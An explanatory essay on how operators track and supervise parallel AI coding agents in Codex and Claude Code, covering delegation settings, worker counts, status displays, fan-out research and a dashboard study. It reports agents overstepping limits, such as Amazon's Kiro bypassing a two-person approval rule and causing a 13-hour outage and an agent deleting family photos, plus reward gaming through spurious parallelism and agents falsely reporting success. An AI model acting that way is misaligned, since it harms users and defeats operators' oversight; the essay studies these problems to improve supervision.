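At the end of October 2026, the Codex desktop app let people who reopened it after a quit or crash choose whether to resume their interrupted chats. From 10 November it resumed eligible chats automatically, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). OpenAI presumably made the change to save people from restarting each chat. But anyone who quit the app to halt an agent could restart the agent by reopening the app within a day.

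### When Codex starts workers

According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex started workers only when the operator explicitly asked, and OpenAI kept this rule in June. An operator who asked Codex to convert 40 files without mentioning agents could expect a single agent to do it.

By 3 September the rule had exceptions. Codex on the operator's own computer still delegated on direct request, but it also delegated when a project's standing instructions required it. Those instructions can be in a file called AGENTS.md or in a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for a type of task. A colleague who adds one line to AGENTS.md can therefore change how Codex handles everyone else's requests. For the others this is an inherited change, which they can't detect from the wording of their own requests.

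In ChatGPT Work, the operator has to ask for workers at most intelligence levels, but at the Ultra level ChatGPT may start them unasked if working in parallel would significantly improve speed or quality. It is less clear whether Ultra has the same effect in Codex. OpenAI's *gpt 5.6* compares running several agents in parallel to "ultra mode in Codex" and lists the benefits as shorter waits and better results on divisible tasks. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a user shared a configuration meant to keep workers from inheriting Ultra's tendency to delegate.

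Ultra also sets the model's reasoning effort to its highest level. An operator may select it only to make the model think longer about a hard problem, but in doing so also gives up the decision about when to start workers. This resembles an indirect mode change in an aircraft. Claude Code also puts ultracode in its effort menu, but as a separate switch with its own name. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models in July, it left users to work out which of the many models, reasoning levels and subscriptions suited them, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

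A choice about delegation can also outlast the task it was meant for. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a setting in Codex with three values. By default, the model is instructed to start workers only on explicit request. Under "proactive", a new instruction cancels that requirement and lets the model delegate whenever parallel work would help. Under "none", the model gets no guidance, so its behavior is harder to predict. The chosen value stays in force until a later message specifies another. If an operator selects "proactive" for a large migration and then asks for a small correction, the model is still in proactive mode.

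Codex's workers inherit permissions as Claude Code's do, but the inheritance is stronger in one respect. If the operator changes the approval settings during a session, Codex applies the change to new workers even when a worker's own configuration file specifies something else. An operator who set up a cautious reviewer in advance might therefore get a less restricted one. Bugs can also break the documented rules. An update on 18 November fixed a bug that caused workers to lose restrictions on what they could do. Before the update, even an operator who knew the rules could have been wrong about what a worker was able to do.

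The rule for choosing a worker's model also changed. In May, if the operator did not specify a model, Codex could pick one to suit the task. By September, the worker used the main agent's model unless the operator or a settings file specified another. The same configuration could therefore put workers on a cheap, fast model in May and on the most expensive one in September.

### Mode confusion and the evidence

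The documentation shows that operators could miss these changes, but not how many do. Public incidents offer some evidence of the harm that can follow when people don't know what an agent is doing or can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 695 incidents from two databases and identified 12 kinds of failure, several of which could occur in the same incident.

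The most relevant category, "boundary violation", applied to 261 incidents in which an agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Another 38 involved "limited visibility", in which people could not tell what an agent was doing, had done or planned to do next. In one, a user asked Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

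An engineer at Amazon assigned the company's Kiro agent to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues classify this as authority that extended beyond its original purpose. They do not establish whether the engineer knew what access the agent had, so it is unclear whether the incident involved mode confusion.

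None of the 12 categories is mode confusion itself. Wang and colleagues mention mode errors and automation surprises as reasons why failures can go unnoticed, but they did not count them. Counting them would have been difficult, because incident reports rarely record which approvals an agent needed or whether it was working in the background. A researcher would also need to know what the operator believed at the time. The counts reflect only what became public, and operators cannot report a change of mode they never discovered.

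The categories are more dependable than the counts. When the researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fit the existing categories. All 12 kinds of failure also occurred both when people took part in each step and when agents worked largely alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on the agent's configuration as well as the model. This supports paying attention to settings, although it comes from comparing different incidents rather than from changing one setting and observing the result.

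In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission prompt for an obviously dangerous command during a coding task. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that operators can approve a change without taking in what they are approving, though Anthropic used the result to justify its new default, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. A prompt that shows a whole plan may work better, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The screen that lists a workflow's phases before launch looks more like a plan, but Anthropic did not report how often people reject it.

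Neither study asked operators which mode they thought was active, so the comparison with cockpits is an inference from similar design. In both settings, the system can change modes without a direct command, and the effects may appear only later. Some differences could make mode confusion less common among operators of agents. For example, Claude Code names the current permission mode in the status bar, which is clearer than the vanishing "ALT" in Rushby's example. Like the light that Rushby added, the label helps only operators who check it, and neither study tested whether operators do.

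## How can an operator tell how many workers are running?

An operator who suspects that a setting has turned one agent into dozens can check the number in several places in Claude Code. These places can show different numbers at the same moment and all be right, because they count different things.

In the migration of 40 files, the plan has one assignment per file. A worker exists only once Claude Code has started an agent on an assignment, so early in the run there are fewer workers than assignments. A worker that stalls and starts over makes another attempt, so attempts can outnumber workers. All the workers may belong to a single session. The operating system also keeps track of running programs, called processes, and their number may not match any of these counts.

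The right unit to count depends on what the operator wants to decide. Someone estimating the cost should count attempts, because the run's total includes the tokens used by stalled attempts. Someone wondering when the run will finish needs the number of assignments left. Before editing a file by hand, an operator needs to know about every worker that could still change it, including any from a run they thought they had stopped.

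### What each screen in Claude Code counts

Agent view lists every background session the operator has started, across all projects, but not the workers inside those sessions. Anthropic notes that an ordinary command run as a background job, such as a test suite, also gets a row, even though no AI model is involved.

Interactive sessions, which the operator starts in a terminal, do not appear in agent view until the operator moves them to the background. The sample screen in Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view* lists two sessions under the heading "Working", but one is asleep until its next scheduled run in four minutes. The "Completed" heading includes sessions that failed or that the operator stopped.

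A small hint at the bottom of an ordinary session is easier to misread. It can show "2 agents" while ten are working, because it counts only the background sessions waiting for the operator's input.

The command `claude agents --json`, intended for scripts, gives a fuller list that includes interactive sessions and labels each session as interactive or background. But it still prints one entry per session, with no field for the number of workers inside.

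An operator can see workers only in the session that started them. Subagents appear in a panel below the input box, and the command `/tasks` lists everything running in the background of that session. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent that succeeds leaves the panel at once but stays in the task list for 30 seconds, marked as done. One that fails leaves the task list but stays in the panel for 30 seconds. An operator who looks away for a minute may therefore find a failed subagent in neither place, although its transcript stays on disk for 30 days by default.

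Subagents can start other subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. The panel shows them as a tree, and a label such as "(+3)" means three of a worker's descendants are still in the panel. A subagent normally waits for the workers it started, so if a reviewer starts three verifiers, four workers are unfinished but only three are working.

Claude Code also limits the number of subagents. When 20 are running in a session, Claude's next attempt to start one fails. But an operator can't treat 20 as a firm maximum, because the software does not enforce the limit while ultracode is on or check it when Claude resumes a finished subagent. Workflow agents and teammates have separate limits.

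For scripted workflows, the `/workflows` command lists runs, including finished ones. Anthropic says each entry shows the run's current phase and how many of its agents have finished. In the progress view, the operator can filter a phase's workers by status.

Besides the default limit of 16 workflow agents at once, an independent guide, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, gives a limit of 1,000 per run and notes that computers with few processor cores run fewer than 16 at once. Anthropic's description of the Bun translation says that "hundreds of agents working in parallel" wrote the files. If that phase was a single run with the default limit, at most 16 of them were working at any given moment, and the rest were waiting or had finished. But Sumner may have run several workflows at once or used a higher limit.

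### Retries, leftovers and empty results

When a workflow agent stalls and Claude Code restarts it, the progress view adds "(retry 1)" to the agent's name and shows "attempt 2 (stalled)" in its details. Both labels describe the same restart, because the first retry is the second attempt. The word "stalled" apparently gives the reason for the restart, but an operator could take it to mean that the new attempt has stalled too.

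Claude Code allows each worker six attempts, so a run with 40 assignments could make up to 240 attempts even if nobody stopped and relaunched it. If the sixth attempt stalls, the worker fails. According to Anthropic, the run continues with an empty result if the worker was one of a parallel group, but ends with an error if the script was waiting for that worker alone.

A worker in a parallel group can end without producing anything. If a display reads "24 finished", 24 workers no longer need to run, but fewer than 24 files may have been converted.

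Relaunching a run can add attempts without adding assignments. Suppose a script starts workers A, B, C and D in that order, and only B fails. On a relaunch, Claude Code reuses A's saved result and runs B again. It also reruns C and D, although both succeeded, because the script starts them after B. The plan still has four assignments, but the workers have now made seven attempts.

Workers from a stopped run can also keep going for a while. The run stays in the task panel until all its agents' processes exit, and Claude Code does not relaunch it before then, so that two copies of the same agent never run at once. If the operator stops the run a second time, Claude Code signals the remaining processes again.

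Other software also distinguishes a task that has been asked to stop from one that has stopped. Docker's *background agents* describes a system in which a task that has been told to stop can still count as unfinished while it shuts down. An agent waiting for that task waits until it has exited, not just until the stop request is acknowledged. This matters to an operator who wants to edit a file, because a worker that has not exited may still be able to change it.

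### Fifteen workers, and a screen that shows none

Suppose the 40-file migration is running as a workflow in an ordinary terminal session, on a computer that can run ten workflow agents at once. Of the 40 assignments, 24 have ended, ten are active and six have not started. One active worker is on its second attempt, and no other worker has needed a retry.

In another terminal, the operator has an interactive session with three active subagents. The operator stopped a different workflow in the main session earlier, but two of that workflow's workers have not exited.

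That makes 15 active workers (10 + 3 + 2). The migration has begun 35 attempts, one for each of the 34 assignments that have started, plus the retry. The table compares what each display should show according to Anthropic's documentation.

| Where the operator looks | What appears | What is missing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Progress view of the migration, filtered to running agents | 10 workers | The other 5 active workers |
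| List of workflows in the main session | 24 finished agents in the migration | The session in the other terminal |
| Task panel in the main session | The migration, and the stopped run | The session in the other terminal |
| Subagent panel in the other terminal | 3 workers | The 12 in the main session |
| Agent view | Neither session | All 15 workers |
| `claude agents --json` | 2 interactive sessions | Any count of their workers |

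Agent view is the most likely to mislead here. Despite its name, it could show no sessions while 15 agents are active, because both sessions are interactive and so neither has a row.

The way an operator opens agent view can also change the count. Pressing the left arrow key in the main session opens agent view but moves the session to the background, which interrupts the migration. Claude Code first warns the operator how many workers would stop. If the operator continues and Claude relaunches the workflow, the ten active workers start over. That would bring the total to 45 attempts, assuming none of the 24 finished workers had failed. Opening agent view from a separate terminal avoids the interruption.

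To reach 15, the operator has to add up the ten workers in the progress view, the three in the other terminal and those left over from the stopped run. Anthropic's documentation says that the stopped run stays in the task panel, but it doesn't mention a count of the run's remaining workers. The operator may therefore know only that at least one has not exited. The leftover workers barely affect when the migration will finish, but they matter a great deal if they were editing the same files.

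The operating system's process list can show that something is still running, but it is a poor way to count workers. Each background session has its own Claude Code process and another that hosts its terminal, and a supervisor process manages all the sessions. Any command a worker runs, such as the type checker, adds at least one more process, and some commands continue after the worker's turn ends. Claude Code also leaves a finished session's process running for about an hour before stopping it.

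A much larger case was an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt established only afterwards that roughly 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another during it (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

### Threads in Codex

In Codex, each worker has its own thread, a conversation separate from the main one. As of May 2026, OpenAI documented a default limit of six open threads and an `/agent` command for switching between active ones. By default, a worker could not start workers of its own, so an operator usually had only one layer of workers to count.

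An open thread doesn't always have a working agent in it. OpenAI says operators can ask Codex to close completed threads, which implies that a thread can stay open after its worker finishes. The limit of six applies to open threads, so a completed one presumably still counts toward it. An operator who counts six open threads might have only two workers still busy.

*Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post by an outside developer, includes a sample listing of the main agent and four workers. The listing marks two workers as active, one as idle and one as completed. Each worker's name includes the name of the agent that started it, so the completed worker appears beneath the security reviewer that delegated to it. An operator could reasonably count two workers by including only the active ones, or four by including all that have taken part. The post dates from April, and OpenAI may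 have changed the format since.

Codex also has an experimental batch feature that makes missing results easier to notice. The operator supplies a table with one row per item, and Codex starts a worker for each row. When the batch ends, Codex exports the rows with each item's status and most recent error. If a worker exits without reporting a result, its row contains an error.

For the migration, this would produce 40 rows, with any failures marked. Claude Code's sample script drops empty results, so it could return 39 rows without reporting that one is missing. An operator who uses workflows can get much the same protection by asking for a script that reports the number of assignments, successes and failures.

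### How a status row is made

Each row in agent view shows a state and a short description. The software that runs the session sets the state based on whether Claude is using a tool, is waiting for permission or has ended with an error. If a session or another program writes a different value into the stored state, Claude Code replaces it at the next update.

The description comes from an AI model. While a session is working, Claude Code takes the description from the session's recent output and updates it at most once every 15 seconds. A small, inexpensive model writes a new summary when a turn ends, and also every few minutes during a long turn so that the summary doesn't become too outdated.

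One row in Anthropic's sample screen has the status "Completed" and the description "result: 14 SFX exported to assets/audio", where "SFX" means sound effects. The status is good evidence that the session finished without stopping on an error. The description shows only how a model summarized the outcome. The operator can open the folder and count the sound effects, but someone has to listen to them to judge their quality.

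The state "working" covers both a session that is making progress and one that keeps repeating the same failed command. The description can help the operator tell them apart only if the session's output mentions the repetition. "Failed" can mean only that the operator switched off the computer, because a session that was working at the time appears as failed if the operator returns within 48 hours.

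The icon at the start of each row uses color and animation to show the session's state, and shape to show whether its process is running. In the sample screen, a session that finished recently still has a live process, while another completed session's process has exited. An operator who counted every live process as a working agent would therefore count too many.

Some rows also link to a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. The link turns green when automated checks have passed and no review is blocking the merge. A green link is better evidence about the work than the description because it depends on checks of the code itself, although those checks may be weak. Yellow is less informative because it can mean that checks are still running or that they have failed.

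An operator can also ask Claude how many workers are running, but the answer is again generated text. Claude receives a notification when each ordinary subagent finishes, so its answer about those has some basis but may be briefly out of date. The progress view is a better source for a workflow in progress, because the intermediate results go to the script and Claude may have little information about them unless it checks.

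### When many workers do little in parallel

Even an accurate count does not show how much time the workers are saving. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, encountered this problem when it trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct other agents. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes "serial collapse", in which an orchestrator that could divide a task falls back on a single agent. The company's announcement of the model describes this as a common failure.

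To prevent it, Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator during training for starting workers. But that reward creates an incentive to start workers for their own sake. The report calls the result "spurious parallelism": the orchestrator starts many workers without dividing the task in a meaningful way. Moonshot therefore added a reward for completed assignments, which gives the formula:

*total reward = λ₁ × reward for starting workers + λ₂ × rate of completed assignments + reward for the final result*

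The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the two additional rewards count. Moonshot reduced both to zero during training, so by the end only the final result mattered. The completion reward makes it harder to gain reward from workers that never finish, but a worker can still finish an assignment that nobody needed.

Moonshot also measured the length of a run in a way that gives no credit for the number of workers. It divides a run into stages, and in each stage the main agent either uses a tool itself or starts a group of workers. A stage lasts as long as the main agent's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in the group:

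*critical steps = sum over all stages of (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest worker)*

For example, suppose a task takes 40 steps of work, and the main agent needs one more step to start any workers.

| How the agents divide the 40 steps | Workers | Critical steps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The main agent takes all 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Four workers take 10 each | 4 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| One worker takes 37 and three take 1 each | 4 | 1 + 37 = 38 |

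A display that counted the workers started would show four in both of the last two cases. When the work is divided evenly, the four finish in about a quarter of the time a single agent would need, but in the uneven case they save only two steps.

Moonshot's results show that dividing work can help. On tasks that required finding many items, Kimi K2.5 with workers was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score for finding the right items rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. The problems Moonshot describes arose from incentives in training, so they do not show how often a finished product starts useless workers.

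They are not unique to Moonshot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of training methods, lists the same behavior, which it calls "pseudo-parallelism," as one of five recurring failures. Another is free-riding, in which one worker contributes almost nothing but receives the same reward as the rest.

*SwarmBench* (2026) compared finished models as orchestrators and measured the number of workers separately from the time they saved. Its "parallelism rate" is the average number of workers running at once. Its "parallelism gain" is the time the work would have taken if done one piece at a time, divided by the time it actually took. If an hour's work takes 20 minutes, the gain is three.

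The model with the most workers running at once does not necessarily save the most time. Kimi K2.5 had the most, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number of workers. Newer models have since replaced these, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The operator of the migration therefore can't reliably use the count of ten active workers to predict when the run will end. If nine are about to finish and the tenth has an unusually long file, the run will last at least as long as that file takes. The operator can open the tenth worker in the progress view and check its recent tool calls to see whether it is still making progress.

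## How many agents can one person follow, and do dashboards help?

An operator who knows that ten agents are running can't necessarily follow all ten. Robotics researchers studied this limit two decades ago, when they wanted one person to direct several robots at once. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots a person can keep usefully at work. Their way of estimating it also helps explain what a dashboard can do for an operator of AI agents.

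### An estimate from robotics

The simplest estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of the operator's attention. During those 12 minutes, the operator can spend 3 minutes on each of four other agents, and by then the original agent needs attention again. That makes five agents in all:

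*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1 = 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5*

Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* by asking what share of a person's time one robot takes. Each agent in the example takes 3 of every 15 minutes, or a fifth of the person's time, so one person can manage five.

A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes more time to reach the next obstacle, but the job also takes longer. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing those instructions could cancel out the gain. An operator who spends an hour writing detailed instructions so that an agent can work alone for an hour has a fan-out of only two by the formula.

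In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. The simplest robot stopped at any obstacle, another bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and the most capable planned a path around those it could sense. Groups of eight people competed for prizes, and each person had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to need. At regular intervals, Olsen and Wood counted how many were active, and they took the average as the fan-out.

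| Type of robot | Many obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Many obstacles, on a smaller display |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a path around them | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The number of robots, or agents, that one person can supervise is not fixed. With the most capable robots, fan-out ranged from four to nine depending on the maze and the screen. The smaller display lowered fan-out, even with the same robots and density of obstacles, because people had to scroll. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

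Olsen and Wood also found that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. They first gave a robot a random goal and timed how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were longer than those seen with human operators, who redirected robots they saw heading for dead ends or did not trust them with distant goals. Olsen and Wood then measured how long each robot stayed active between commands instead. A recent dissertation, *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), similarly argues that older models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes what a robot can do with how people behave. By the same reasoning, even if a test shows that an AI agent can work alone for three hours, a careful operator may not leave it alone that long.

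### Agents that wait for the operator

The simple estimate leaves no delay between the moment an agent needs help and the moment it gets it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of delay for people supervising uncrewed aircraft. An aircraft may have to queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not realized that it needs attention, which they describe as a loss of situation awareness. Both delays go into the denominator:

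*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + lost-awareness time) + 1*

Suppose each agent in the example waits 1 minute in the queue and another 2 minutes because the operator has not noticed it. The table shows the effect of each delay.

| Delays included | Calculation | Fan-out |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | 12 ÷ 3 + 1 | 5 |
| Queueing only | 12 ÷ (3 + 1) + 1 | 4 |
| Lost awareness only | 12 ÷ (3 + 2) + 1 | 3.4 |
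| Both | 12 ÷ (3 + 1 + 2) + 1 | 3 |

A dashboard that immediately alerted the operator to every request would remove the time agents spend waiting to be noticed, raising fan-out from three to four. Fan-out would remain below the original five because agents would still wait while the operator dealt with others.

Cummings and Mitchell offer the formula as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. It may overstate the effect of queues, because while one agent waits, the operator is working on another, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. The simple estimate is on the high side because it leaves the operator no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance got significantly worse once people were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, 70% of each 15-minute cycle is 10.5 minutes, enough for three and a half agents even if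 none ever waits.

To measure the delays, the researchers had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on bombing missions. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Delays caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for delays caused by queueing. When the researchers put the measured delays into the formula for the harder session, the predicted fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display.

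Three people used each of the four displays. One display showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. With the most automated display, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even with this display, lost awareness remained a problem, and the predicted fan-out was 36% lower than it would have been without delays.

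The display with suggestions seems to have backfired, because people who used it fixated on perfecting the schedule and neglected aircraft that needed attention. In the harder session, they lost significantly more time this way than people with the most automated display. With only three people per display, differences between individuals could explain much of this. The researchers also had to infer lost awareness from inactivity, so they may have counted moments when someone had noticed a problem and was thinking about it. Still, the result suggests that a helpful feature on an agent dashboard can draw attention away from the agents that most need it.

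### How AI workers differ from robots

Cummings and Mitchell's formula applies to vehicles that are alike and independent, but workers on the same codebase often differ and depend on each other. When the workers on files 12 and 31 make conflicting edits, the operator has to think about both together, and the time this takes can't be assigned to either worker alone.

It is also harder to say when an agent's neglect time ends. A robot stuck behind a rock has visibly stopped making progress, but an AI agent that misunderstands its instructions in the second minute may continue for another ten and report success. The operator would count 12 minutes in which the agent needed no help, although it needed correcting for most of them.

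The time an agent takes to finish a task also varies widely. One regular user of agents interviewed for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) said a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The formula uses averages, but some agents will sometimes finish at the same time, and all but one must then wait for the operator.

Waiting usually does less harm with software than with aircraft. A neglected aircraft may fly into danger, but a coding agent that has stopped to ask a question only loses time. An operator who doesn't mind some idle agents can therefore start more than the formula gives. This is less safe when an agent has permission to continue without asking, because it may make a mistake worse while the operator is busy elsewhere.

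With an orchestrator, it is unclear what to count. The 2025 dissertation criticizes older models for covering only one-to-one interaction between a person and each robot. In a scripted run, the operator gives one instruction and 40 workers report to the script. It may make more sense to calculate how many runs an operator can supervise, and to include the time spent checking each run's combined result in the interaction time.

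That checking time creates a further problem for the formula. An agent that works alone for longer usually produces more for the operator to review, so interaction time grows along with neglect time. If each minute of an agent's work takes *r* minutes to review, and the operator does nothing else with the agent, the neglect times cancel out:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (r × neglect time) + 1 = 1 ÷ r + 1*

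An operator can follow five agents if review takes a quarter as long as the work, but only two if it takes just as long. Having agents work for a day instead of an hour does not change these numbers unless review also becomes quicker relative to the work.

### Reading speed and writing speed

An operator who tried to read everything a single agent writes would fall behind. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions of their own everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, containing some 430,000 tool calls. Long and colleagues take an output speed of 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second from this study. At the usual approximation of three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 1,500 to 2,100 words per minute.

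Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants and found an average reading speed of 238 words per minute for English non-fiction. While an agent is writing, it therefore produces text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. If the agent wrote without stopping, *r* would be between six and nine, and the operator's fan-out would be about 1.1 or 1.2. Three agents writing at once would produce 19 to 27 times as much text as one person could read.

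These figures exaggerate the gap over a whole session, because agents stop writing while they wait for tests and other tools. But they may also understate it, because the average reading speed is for ordinary prose, and people probably read more slowly when checking whether unfamiliar code is correct. Either way, anyone supervising several busy agents has to leave most of the output unread.

### How developers supervise agents now

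Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched agents at work. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning, and those who checked its action log did so quickly. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an agent running unusually long. The researchers suggest that live monitoring was rare because the developers divided their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly and that were easy to check afterward.

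Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer said that giving an agent the right information rarely got it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. After each correction to finished code, the developer had to review all of it again, because the agent might have changed other parts. Both problems add to interaction time, so an operator who knows that an agent needs help may still take a long time to provide it.

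To save time in review, the developers took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as proof of correct code, or checked an agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything that looked wrong. When the work involved a programming language or library they did not know, some simply trusted the agent. One developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

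Not everyone used these shortcuts for important work. One developer who contributed to a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. People were more relaxed about prototypes. The same person may therefore be able to follow several agents building a prototype but only one changing a payment system.

Long and colleagues held their interviews in June 2026, almost a year later, and sought out people who ran several agents at once. Half of their 14 participants were doctoral students working as research interns. On average, participants spent 45% of their coding time running several sessions in parallel and 49% running one. Three sessions was typical, and apart from the person who had sent small jobs to 20 agents, nobody had run more than eight. The match with the worked example is a coincidence, because the example's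 minutes are invented.

Participants often started a second session because they were tired of waiting for the first. One said that with five or six sessions running, they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort.

Much of that effort went into preparation. Eleven participants divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. One who let tasks overlap found that reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one at a time. Seven kept written logs of what they had asked for and what each agent had decided. Another switched between two windows without a log and could no longer remember or find what they had told the first agent.

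Ten participants arranged their screens to see every session at a glance, and the other four gave each session a full screen. Both groups missed updates when they looked away. Participants wanted to know when an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but participants missed them most often. One participant described returning to a session and finding it stuck. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this kind of delay to lost awareness, and it suggests that a display of which agents need attention could help even someone with only three agents.

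Like the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, these interviews do not show how common the habits are, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately. The two groups may differ as much because the samples were different as because practice changed over the year.

### Sixteen developers with and without ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to address problems they had found in interviews, and tested it in August 2026. It runs alongside the developer's usual coding tools and has three parts.

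The planning screen analyzes a list of tickets, which are short descriptions of changes to make. It shows which tickets depend on each other, which would edit the same file, and which agent should do what and in what order. The developer can change this plan. The logger then records every session at three levels of detail, from the complete record to a one-line summary.

The dashboard shows a card for each task under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next". A running task's card is blue. It turns yellow and blinks if the agent asks a question, reports an error or is inactive for a long time, and turns green when the agent reports completion. The developer opens the agent's session to answer a question or check the work. An AI model writes the summaries and helps decide which cards need attention, so either can be wrong.

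Sixteen developers and researchers each worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, using ParallelPilot for only one of them. The order of the apps and conditions varied between participants. Without ParallelPilot, participants had GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and could ask it for a plan, open several sessions and keep notes. All had tried running agents in parallel, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it.

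Each app came with six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two others had to be done in order, and the remaining two were independent. One ticket per app required a decision about how the product should behave. Participants did not have to review code or merge changes.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
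| Participants who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

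The 63% rise in tickets per minute is large. The researchers compared screen recordings with the finished code to confirm that participants had made the changes they reported. The study may understate the benefit because of its time limit and the number of tickets, since most people with ParallelPilot completed every ticket and had none left to do.

However, only people using ParallelPilot watched a five-minute video about the tool and the supervision practices behind it, so the advice may explain some of the improvement. As some evidence of this, six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, for example by asking which tickets would affect the same file. This carryover would have made the measured difference smaller than the combined effect of the tool and advice.

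### What the dashboard contributed

The experiment cannot show how much the dashboard helped, because participants used it together with the planning screen and the logger. The planner also did work that participants would otherwise have had to do or request, so part of the gain may have come from more automation rather than from a better display.

Two other findings suggest that planning was important. People who reported the largest improvements in coordination tended to have the largest gains in completed work, while improvements in monitoring were associated with feeling more efficient. These correlations are weak evidence because the study had only 16 participants. Long and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues in which tools that were better at finding dependencies and dividing up work made coding about twice as fast and raised the share of tests passed by 14%.

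Participants rated the dashboard 6.88 out of 7 for usefulness, the highest rating of any part of the tool. It was probably the main reason they noticed much more often when an agent needed them. But participants were judging their own awareness, and nobody paused the task to check whether they knew what each agent was doing. They also knew which condition used the new tool, which may have influenced their ratings.

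The peak of 3.25 agents may partly reflect ParallelPilot's default plan, which uses three. The tickets also limited how many agents were useful. Two tickets shared a file and two others had to be done in order, so if only one agent at a time worked on each pair, no more than four agents could work at once. Olsen and Goodrich call this "task saturation", when the task cannot use more robots even though the person could still supervise more. The experiment therefore shows that ParallelPilot helped people work with about three agents for 20 minutes, but not whether it would help with ten.

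### Noticing a problem and correcting it

The rating for noticing when an agent needed attention rose by more than two and a half points. The ratings for control and for success in redirecting agents rose by less than half a point, and neither improvement was significant. Participants' trust in the output and their confidence in delegating without watching did not improve significantly either. Nine participants saw no difference in how easily they could verify the agents' work, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without it.

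Participants' comments suggest an explanation. Without ParallelPilot, they had to work out what each agent had been doing whenever they returned to it. This was tiring, but two said it also strengthened their memory of the work. With the dashboard, one participant described "giving up my internal representation", and another reported "not thinking as hard". A third said they were more inclined to keep moving and less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

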